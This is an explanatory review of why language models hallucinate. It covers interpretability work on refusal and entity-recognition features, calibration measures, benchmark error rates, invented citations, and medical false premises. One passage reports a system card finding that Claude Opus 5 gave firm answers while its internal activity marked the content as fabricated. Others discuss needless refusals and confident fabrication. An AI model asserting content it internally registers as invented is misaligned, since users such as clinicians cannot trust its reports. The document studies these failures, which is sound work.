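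When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate more general ones for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by artificially activating the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, an unfamiliar name, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

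This arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. On the Karpathy question, several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the "can't answer" group enough to prevent a refusal, and the model produced a plausible title from Karpathy's field. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined.

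A model could make the same mistake when asked for a paper by a famous cardiologist, or when asked about a drug whose name appears often in the training text but whose trial results do not. It might even treat an invented drug name as familiar if the name ends in "-mab", though Lindsey and colleagues did not test drug names.

Lindsey and colleagues' account explains only part of the behaviour. Activating the unknown-name features on the question about Jordan did not make the model decline, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. They also estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are the successes. Those cases show that the mechanism exists in one model, but not how many of that model's false statements it causes.

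### Familiar and unfamiliar names in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. For instance, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated a known-name feature, while the altered title "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-name feature.

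They then changed these features in the chat models. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Altering the model's parameters so that it could no longer use the feature made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent a fact. The normal model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but with the known-name feature strengthened it gave 1 August 1994. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

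The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Later parts of the model normally use the name to retrieve facts about it. Strengthening the feature made them use the name less, even when it was known to the model.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained version of Gemma, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. The model had apparently learned during pretraining to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training connected that distinction to the wording of a refusal. This fits the two replies about Michael Batkin, since only the chat assistant declined to answer.

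A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person or thing named, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In an older Gemma model they found one that also responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown" in ordinary text. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model answered all these questions, so the feature's activity did not prevent the wrong answers.

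### When the signal is too weak

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why a model answers despite such warnings. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the task was to recognise unanswerable questions. These included questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that did not contain the answer, and questions that required a missing document.

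For each question, they compared two scores before the model wrote anything:

Δ = z_answer − z_abstain

where z_answer is the highest score of any token that could begin an answer, and z_abstain is the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention. If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, which at a temperature of 1 makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The sign of Δ matched what the models went on to write in 97.6 per cent of cases. The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, but for 27 per cent of them it was still zero or above.

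Nguyen and colleagues then attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components and trained the gates to identify which components the decision to answer or abstain depended on. In a typical model, it depended on about 5 per cent of them. The components that promote answering generally act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act in later ones, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

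Moderately amplifying the abstaining components cut unsupported answers by about a third but raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32 to 42 per cent. Even amplifying these components a thousandfold left many unsupported answers, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated needless refusals.

Removing the abstaining components changed more decisions from abstaining to answering than the reverse, as expected. But removing the answering components had a larger effect in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, besides pushing the model to answer, these components carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

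One study describes hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, but its evidence only partly supports this. A small program trained to read the activity of certain components of the models made the right decision 81 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models did by default. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not act on, but almost a fifth of the program's decisions were still wrong. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, and a question about an obscure drug usually has an answer that the model never learned.

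The findings seem to conflict with those on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku declines by default, whereas these ten models first build up a preference for answering. The models may differ, or the kind of question may matter. An unanswerable question can consist entirely of familiar words and names, and familiar names suppress Haiku's default of declining. Neither study traced both kinds of question in the same model.

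### Probability, reported confidence and tone

A reader could judge a model's certainty by the probability it assigns to its words, the confidence it reports when asked, or the tone of its prose. These signals can conflict, though people often treat them as the same thing.

The probability of a word is a poor guide to the probability of a claim. A model asked for a common fever medicine might give "paracetamol" a probability of 50 per cent and "acetaminophen" 45 per cent. These are two names for the same drug, so neither figure reflects the 95 per cent the model gives the drug. A sentence can also open with very probable words, such as "The recommended dose is", and continue with a number the model is guessing.

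One way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to show it the question and the proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare its scores for the tokens "True" and "False". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used this method with Qwen3-14B, whose parameters are public. If "True" scores 2.0 and "False" scores 0.5, the probability of "True" is about 82 per cent, counting only those two tokens, but ordinary chatbots don't show users this figure.

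Users can ask the chatbot how confident it is, but it writes "90 per cent" by predicting tokens, as it writes everything else. Studies reviewed by Terven and colleagues found that confidence stated in words is often too high, although specific training can make it more informative. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, and it favoured "Yes" even for names it did not know. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every factual question, but adjusting the recognition features only slightly changed its answers about what it knew.

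The tone of a reply is even less informative. A model can also give the wrong reason for refusing to answer. When Gemma declined to give Wilson Brown's birth date, it wrote that it had no access to "real-time information", though a birth date doesn't require any. When Ferrando and colleagues forced it to decline a question about the basketball player LeBron James, it gave much the same reason, though their intervention had caused the refusal.

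Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked for the one further question a doctor should ask. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain and gave reasons, including that it could point to an acute heart condition. The suggestion was excellent, because chest pain helps to distinguish heart failure from an acute blockage. But the man's symptoms had contributed only weakly to the model's features for acute heart disease, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two conditions. A convincing rationale in the reply is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

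### How post-training separates them

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in text, while much of post-training rewards it for producing a good reply. Suppose a model accurately gives one diagnosis a 60 per cent chance of being right and another 40 per cent. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. If it always gives the likelier diagnosis, it is right 60 per cent of the time. Training that rewards right answers will therefore push the model's probability for that diagnosis towards 100 per cent, although the diagnosis is still right in only 60 per cent of cases. This is one way a model can lose the close match between probability and accuracy that OpenAI measured in GPT-4 before post-training.

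Training can make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate, because human raters can favour assured wording whether or not the facts are right. Developers can counter this by adding examples of refusals to the training data, as Google did with Gemma 2, but the model must still learn which questions to refuse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests done before the model's July release, describes such a separation in a much newer model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 gave firm answers while unsure of them more often than its testers had expected. It also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short, plain-language descriptions. When the model invented facts, these descriptions often identified the content as fabricated. Most of the activity came from an early version of Opus 5, in conversations that monitoring had already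 flagged as worrying, and the descriptions may themselves be inaccurate. The finding gives no estimate of how often this happens in normal use.

When Anthropic asked the same model to run an unfamiliar command-line tool whose documentation it could read, the model almost always checked the documentation instead of guessing the command. A model that guesses when it has only its memory may therefore still look things up when it can.

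### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, researchers collect many answers with a confidence for each and compare the confidence with how often the answers are correct. The table shows an invented example, in which a model answers 100 questions about drug doses.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points | 15.0 |
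| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points | 7.8 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0 points | 2.1 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 15 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. Terven and colleagues use another common measure, the Brier score:

Brier = (1/M) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where M is the number of answers, p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A right answer given with 90 per cent confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. In the table, the squared errors add up to 24.9, so the Brier score is 0.249.

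The model got 60 of the 100 doses right. If it had stated 60 per cent confidence every time, its expected calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score would have improved slightly to 0.24, but the figures would not have helped a doctor decide which doses to check. Keeping the three groups and correcting their confidence labels to 70, 50 and 30 per cent would be more useful. It would also reduce the calibration error to zero, and it would lower the Brier score to 0.222.

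Correcting the labels does not identify which answers are wrong, however. If a hospital showed only answers with more than 85 per cent confidence, it would show 60 answers under the original labels, 18 of them wrong, and none under the corrected labels. To show some answers safely, it would need a signal that separates the 42 right answers in the top group from the 18 wrong ones.

Terven and colleagues tried to build a signal for when a model does not know an answer. They corrected the probabilities Qwen assigned to "True" and released only the answers above a threshold of 65 or 85 per cent. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this filter released answers to 20.2 per cent of the questions, and 23.0 per cent of those answers were wrong. They then trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 examples marked right or wrong. Filtering with this judge released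 answers to 30.9 per cent of the questions, and 14.5 per cent of those answers were wrong. Rewarding the answering model for abstaining sensibly brought no consistent gain, though the training budget was small.

On NQ-Open, a second set of general questions, the judge did better than the filter but, given the penalties for errors, worse than a system that always abstained. The method did not transfer reliably even though both sets contain short factual questions in English. A clinic would therefore have to test a model's confidence on the kinds of questions the clinic asks, since good calibration on trivia is little evidence of good calibration on drug doses.

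### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures how models behave without a search engine. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains, including health. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and an abstention counts as zero.

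When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67. This version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the difference between the scores.

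The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is defined as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis recorded an accuracy of 57 per cent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Live in the Future gives the model's hallucination rate as 86 per cent. That rate applies to the other 43 per cent of questions, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all questions (0.86 × 43).

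The table repeats the calculation for newer models. Its last column is the most useful for somebody reading an answer. It shows what share of the answers the model gave were wrong, leaving out partial answers.

| Model and test version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, original | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5, original | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 25% |
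| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 per cent of the questions. Its hallucination rate was 9 points higher than Fable 5's, but its share of wrong answers rose by less than 2 points. Its share of right answers rose by the same amount, so the net score did not change. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100 per cent.

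More accurate models have not always been more cautious. In Anthropic's own run of the test, Opus 5's accuracy was 11 per cent higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 6 per cent higher. Anthropic reports a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

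Google's latest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the current test, at 4 per cent. In April the lowest rate was 17 per cent. LFM3-1.7B now has the next lowest rate, at 8 per cent. Its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model of that size cannot store much knowledge, so it must achieve its low rate mainly by declining to answer.

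These figures describe difficult questions in many fields, and a doctor who asks about a common drug should see fewer errors. The ranking also depends on how heavily errors are penalised. The net score favours any guess more than 50 per cent likely to be right, which is a low standard for a drug dose. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, below the zero for a model that abstained every time, though it might abstain more often if told of the penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most about 4 per cent of all questions, so it would lose no more than about 36 points, against 108 for Fable 5.2.

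## How invented references are put together

A reference gives a paper's authors, date, title, journal and page numbers. A model can reproduce some of these details correctly and make up the others, so an invented reference is often partly true. The true parts can make it look familiar even to a reader who knows the field.

### One reference, field by field

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model gave a complete reference in the requested style, but no such paper exists. The table compares the parts of this reference with the real publications they resemble.

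| Field | What the model wrote | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra, J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote a 2007 paper on product preferences with a third author |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee whose title also starts "RFM and CLV: Using" |
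| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal |
| Year, volume and pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | None found |

The model matched the first four words of the real title, which continues "iso-value curves for customer base analysis", and then switched to a more ordinary phrase. The invented numbers are also plausible. Issue 1 of a volume normally starts on page 1, and volume 12 roughly fits the date, since the journal's volume 14 appeared in 2013. Niimi inferred the origins from the overlap, because nobody can trace a model's words to particular sources with certainty.

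The model writes a reference one token at a time, like any other text. The surname Chitturi makes Raghunathan more likely because the two have published together, and the topic makes "RFM and CLV" more likely. Each token fits the words before it, but the model never compares the finished reference with a list of real papers. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in computer science, where a model may combine the surname Vaswani, from a famous 2017 paper, with a leading conference and some of the field's usual vocabulary. References also follow a rigid format that is easy to imitate and has a place for the volume and page numbers, whether or not the model has learned them.

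### What GPT-4.1 remembered

To find out which papers the model could cite correctly without a search engine, Niimi asked it for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

Niimi used a paper's citation count, the number of other works that cite it, as a rough measure of how often the model had met it in training. For papers that existed, a similarity score compared the model's record with the real one, with 1 meaning practically identical. The line that best fitted the scores was

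similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

The line predicts a score of 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000, so a tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 to the score. A record can score fairly high and still contain serious errors. One scored 0.80 although the model had made up the co-authors, journal, volume and pages.

Niimi also reports two thresholds. The lower one, about 90 citations, comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to the same scores after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1:

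rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + exp(2.360 − 0.523 × ln(citations)))

The curve rises gradually, from 0.24 at 10 citations to 0.78 at 1,000. It reaches one half at about 90, but recall does not change sharply there. The upper threshold, 1,248, is the citation count of the least-cited paper that the model reproduced almost perfectly. The model reproduced some more-cited papers just as well, including one with 12 authors, but a high count does not guarantee accuracy. Niimi's examples of errors concern papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

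Some fields of a reference are also more reliable than others. In the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became more reliable at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even above that. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text, but rarely give volumes and pages outside reference lists. The method also favours titles somewhat, because it matched references to real papers mainly by title.

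The accuracy of the publication year was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi concludes that the model hardly learns publication years and instead guesses one from the period when a topic was most active. However, the prompt may have caused part of this result, because it specified recent papers and included the year 2023 in its sample of the required format. In all four published examples of errors, the model wrote 2023, although the papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. The format also put the year before the title, so the model had to write a year before naming the paper.

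Models can also get references to famous papers wrong by blending similar records. The computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 kept the authors, used the second paper's journal and added a subtitle, "A Review and New Perspectives", that neither paper has. It dated the result 2023 and gave the volume as 66. The journal's 2020 volume was 63, so 66 is the volume one would expect for 2023. Niimi counted this as a real paper with errors, although a search for the exact title would find nothing. Other studies distinguish errors from fabrications differently, which affects the rates they report.

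### Why repeated mention is not enough

Invented references are hard to explain with the theory that ties errors to facts found only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues point out in their *Nature* paper that researchers publicise their work, so the same publication tends to appear on personal web pages, in CVs, on publication servers and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore appear only once, yet models are notorious for hallucinating references.

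The theory can still hold because the singleton rate sets only a minimum error rate, and other causes can add errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a catalogue. A database keeps each publication as a separate entry and returns it whole or not at all, while a network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters and has to rebuild a record each time. They offer this as a possible explanation and do not test it.

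People usually ask for several papers on a topic and leave the choice to the model. A model that remembers five famous papers could answer a request for five by listing those, so not knowing obscure papers does not fully explain why it invents references. It must also fail to distinguish the references it remembers from those it is making up.

Niimi's results fit the idea that models store records badly, since GPT-4.1 garbled the records of papers with thousands of citations. They also suggest that counting mentions of a whole paper is too crude. Training text may contain a title hundreds of times and the page numbers only once or twice, so a shortage of data could still explain errors in some fields of a reference. More training text could fill those gaps, but a model that stores records badly would do better with a database to consult.

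### Ten models compared

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI. A program then searched three scholarly databases for each of the 69,557 references the models produced. The share it could not confirm ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten models were small or mid-sized, and Naser left out the largest ones and those specialised in reasoning, so the range does not describe the best models available in 2026.

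By subject, the rate was lowest for AI, at 26.6 per cent, and highest for structural engineering, at 50.1 per cent, with biomedicine at 39.4 per cent. When the models were asked for recent advances, 74.1 per cent of the references failed the check, compared with 55.0 per cent when they were asked for the most important and influential papers. All ten models did worse on recent work, which has had less time to appear in training text and may be too new to be in it at all.

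The program failed to confirm 29,028 references, or 41.7 per cent of the total, which is lower than the rate for either wording (74.1 and 55.0 per cent). The likely explanation is another part of the experiment, in which the prompt listed real papers and told the model to pick five. Nearly all references copied from such a list should be real, which would lower the overall rate. If the two wordings produced similar numbers of references and every copied reference passed the check, about 45,000 references came from memory and 25,000 from the lists.

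The copied references may also distort the ranking of models. The numbers of topics and replies imply that each model gave about 600 replies to prompts with a list. A model that followed the instruction would have copied about 3,000 references in those replies, and GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references in total. Its low rate may therefore be mainly because it copied accurately and offered few references from memory.

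The program's definition of a hallucination, by contrast, makes the rates look too high. The program scored each match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and classed anything under 80 as hallucinated. A reference with the exact title, half the author points and the wrong year scores 70, so it fails, though Niimi would count it as a real paper with errors. Of the references that failed, 58.3 per cent scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and it found that 71 were genuine.

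Lowering the limit to 65 reduces the failure rate for all references from 41.7 to 17.4 per cent, with individual models ranging from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent. Under the rough split between memory and lists, about 27 per cent of references from memory would lack even a probable match. Only 6 per cent of the original failures did not detectably resemble any indexed publication.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues obtained an even wider range, from 14.23 to 94.93 per cent, for 375,440 references from 13 models in 40 fields of computer science. Their program compared only titles and rejected a reference if the best match differed by more than about a word or two in a long title. About half of the models' references failed, compared with 0.4 per cent of the references in real papers. The test therefore rarely rejects a genuine reference, but it counts a real paper with a garbled title as invalid. Its rates cannot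 be compared directly with Naser's.

### Does the request cause the fabrication?

Naser concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", because no model gave a formal reference in 3,030 replies to prompts that did not ask for any. But the instructions told the models not to cite specific papers, and the question repeated this. The result shows that models follow such an instruction, but not what they would do if a user asked an ordinary question without mentioning references.

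Even a neutral prompt would not settle whether a model tends to invent details when citing, because testing this requires replies that contain citations. A model that cites nothing makes no citation errors, but that doesn't show it would cite accurately. Naboulsi's pretrained models raised the same difficulty because they seldom cited anything.

Naser's main prompt also shows why the request is only part of the cause. It told the models to cite at least eight papers, and only ones they were confident existed. A model that can recall only five suitable papers cannot follow both instructions. The minimum of eight encourages it to invent three more, and a user could remove that pressure by asking for fewer. But a model that could reliably identify its own inventions could have stopped at five. Asking for no references would prevent fabricated ones, but any false statements in the text would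 remain, without a source.

### Agreement between models

Comparing several models' answers can help to separate real references from invented ones. Titles given by only one of Naser's models matched a real publication 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent for titles given by two models and 95.6 per cent for those given by three or more. Repeating a prompt to the same model can also help. References that appeared in only one of three attempts matched a real publication 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for those that appeared at least twice.

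Agreement between models helps identify real references because most invented ones are random errors. Names and title words can combine in so many ways that two models will rarely produce the same false reference, whereas a real title has one correct form that both may have learned. The prompts that listed real papers may have inflated these figures. If Naser's calculation included them, several models agreed on a real title because it was in their prompt. The published rates do not separate these cases from recall.

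Models from the same family are also poor checks on each other. GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano shared 54 per cent of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15 to 25 per cent. Two models would also agree on a wrong reference if both had learned it from their training text.

A rule that keeps only references shared between models also favours famous papers. The confirmed references already had median citation counts between 359 and about 1,130, depending on the model, while a typical paper in these four fields has 50 to 100. The rule would discard a genuine paper on a rare disease if only one model cited it.

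Invented references also look slightly different from real ones. The unconfirmed references listed fewer authors, and only 5 per cent of them used "et al.", compared with 22 per cent of the confirmed ones. Naser trained a program on such features alone, without checking any database. Given one confirmed and one unconfirmed reference at random, it rated the unconfirmed one as more suspicious about 88 per cent of the time. The program could help an editor decide which references to look up first, but it is too unreliable to replace looking them up.

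### Medical references

Early tests of ChatGPT on medical topics found very different rates of fabricated and correct references. In April 2023, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 30 short papers for their study *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023). Of the 115 references, 47 per cent were fabricated, 46 per cent were real but inaccurate, and 7 per cent were fully correct. In *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research* (2023), Sharun, Banu and colleagues used the same model and found that 15 per cent of 86 references were fabricated and 76 per cent were correct.

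The requests probably explain much of this difference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for the PubMed number of every paper, and the model got more than 90 per cent of these arbitrary numbers wrong. Sharun and colleagues did not ask for these numbers, and their topics were broad headings such as "stem cells" and "tissue engineering", which have many well-known papers. Walters and Wilder, in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), compared two models on the same 42 general topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 per cent of its references, and the newer GPT-4 18 per cent.

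How thoroughly a subject has been researched also seems to matter within a single medical field. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 to write literature reviews on three mental disorders. Major depression is widely known and heavily studied, binge eating disorder is less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, has the smallest literature of the three. For each disorder, the model wrote a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments.

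GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on depression, 28 per cent on binge eating and 29 per cent on body dysmorphic disorder. Asking for a specialised review had a less consistent effect. The rate for binge eating rose from 17 per cent in the general review to 46 per cent in the specialised one, but the rate for body dysmorphic disorder fell slightly. Each of these figures comes from a single reply with between 17 and 36 references. References in the same reply may share a cause, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 176 references suggests. Still, one would expect a low rate for depression if frequent mention in training text helps recall.

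Of the 141 references to real papers, 64 contained errors. The model got the DOI, a code that links to a publication online, wrong in 38 per cent of the references that should have had one. Volume, issue and page numbers were wrong in 28 to 30 per cent, and titles, authors and journals in about 15 per cent. Niimi found a similar order of errors, except for the year, which was right in 77 per cent of cases here. Linardon and colleagues asked for papers from the last ten years without supplying a sample date, which adds to the suspicion that Niimi's prompt caused some of the wrong years.

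In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested newer models on the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. In March 2026, with search switched off, they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for exactly ten references on each of ten topics, all from 2020 or later, and told them not to fabricate any. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written each one. Of these, 28.3 per cent were completely fabricated and another 26.7 per cent contained errors. The fabrication rate was 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 27 per cent for GPT-5.3 and 50 per cent for Grok-4.

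The models tended to fabricate fewer references on topics with large trials. They fabricated 7 per cent of the references on blood pressure treatment after a brain haemorrhage, against 50 per cent on the use of several brain monitors together, which has no large randomised trials. Seifi and Seyfi noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, and each topic had just 30 references. The requirement for papers from 2020 onwards may also have pushed the models towards work that their training text barely covered.

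DeepSeek-V3 had done far worse in an earlier comparison, *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked the models which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o fabricated a reference in 5 answers, Grok 3 in 15 and DeepSeek-V3 in 82. DeepSeek-V3 also invented a reference for each of 20 unretracted papers, so the retractions did not cause the problem.

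Differences in the task probably explain much of the gap between 8 and 88 per cent for models of the same name. Seifi and Seyfi let the model choose papers on a broad subject, whereas Yao and colleagues wanted one particular and often obscure paper. Developers also sometimes update models without changing their names. The ranking of the three products in the stem cell test is uncertain because ChatGPT supplied links to the relevant papers in some answers, which suggests that it was searching the web.

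Early in that test, DeepSeek usually gave only a title and wrote that the study was "likely" called that. Later it dropped the "likely" and added an author, a journal and a year, though the papers were no more real. Grok 3's invented references generally had all these fields, and it also described the papers' supposed findings. Extra detail is therefore weak evidence that a medical reference exists.

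A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real either. GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 of the fabricated references that Linardon and colleagues found, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Seifi and Seyfi found that models left out the DOI or PubMed number for 54 per cent of fabricated references and 26 per cent of the others. The omission may weakly signal uncertainty, but only GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 left identifiers out. DeepSeek-V3 gave an identifier with all eight of its fabricated references.

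### Real papers that do not support the claim

A model with a search tool can copy a reference from a database or a journal's website instead of rebuilding it from memory. This addresses the storage problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. Seifi and Seyfi cite a study of OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which searches the web before answering. The study found no hallucinations and 83 per cent agreement with published meta-analyses.

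But a search tool does not ensure that the sentence before the reference is true. Suppose a model writes that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a real trial of that drug. The authors, title and DOI may all be correct even though the trial measured only blood pressure. The claim may have come from the model's training data, a guess or a misreading of the abstract, and the model may then have cited the most relevant paper it could find. Most of the memory tests described above would miss this error because they checked only whether a paper existed and whether its details were correct.

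In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error by starting conversations from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge searched for the cited sources, opened the full text where it could, including PDFs, and assessed whether the source supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30 per cent of its output still counted as hallucinated. Fan and colleagues report that unsupported content remained common even when the models could search.

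The 30 per cent rate covers all four subjects, so the rate for medical guidelines alone may be higher or lower. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the conversations ran over several turns, so an early mistake could lead to others. Newer models may also do better than Opus 4.5. The figure shows that access to real sources is not enough to make a model use them correctly, but for these reasons it is not an estimate of the error rate of an ordinary medical search.

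A real paper can also stop being valid support if it is retracted. In the stem cell test, ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers, and it mentioned the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of them. The questions described those papers, so finding them was correct. But a reader given an answer without a warning would have had a real reference to a finding that the journal had withdrawn.

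## False facts, false premises and distorted summaries in medical text

A medical text that cites only real papers can still mislead its readers. The falsehood may come from the user's question or from documents that the model learned from or looked up. A model can also misreport a correct source. Teaching models to abstain when they lack knowledge would prevent only some of these errors, because the model often has text to work from.

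### An invented detail in the question

In August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a test of how chatbots handle false premises in the journal *Communications Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to widely used chatbots. A chatbot failed if it treated the invented term as real. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two of the invented terms from the 300 cases, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

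The six chatbots failed in 50 to 82 per cent of cases, often confidently explaining something that did not exist. In a second round, the researchers added a one-line warning to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate. The average failure rate fell from 66 to 44 per cent, and that of GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53 to 23 per cent. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said the warning cut errors "nearly in half", though the average fell by a third and GPT-4o's rate by more than half.

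The models likely fail in part because real case reports hardly ever mention a test that doesn't exist. After a sentence about a raised serum neurostatin, the most probable continuation is an interpretation of the result. The invented name also consists of familiar parts, and the rest of the case is ordinary medicine, so little in the prompt would make a refusal probable.

The study measured how often models accepted the false detail, not how many of the replies could have harmed a patient. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes it among tests that do not mimic real use, because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. Doctors do not normally invent laboratory tests, but they do mistype drug names and copy errors from old records, and a model that cannot spot "serum neurostatin" may miss those errors too. The rates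 therefore show a weakness, but not how often it causes trouble in a clinic.

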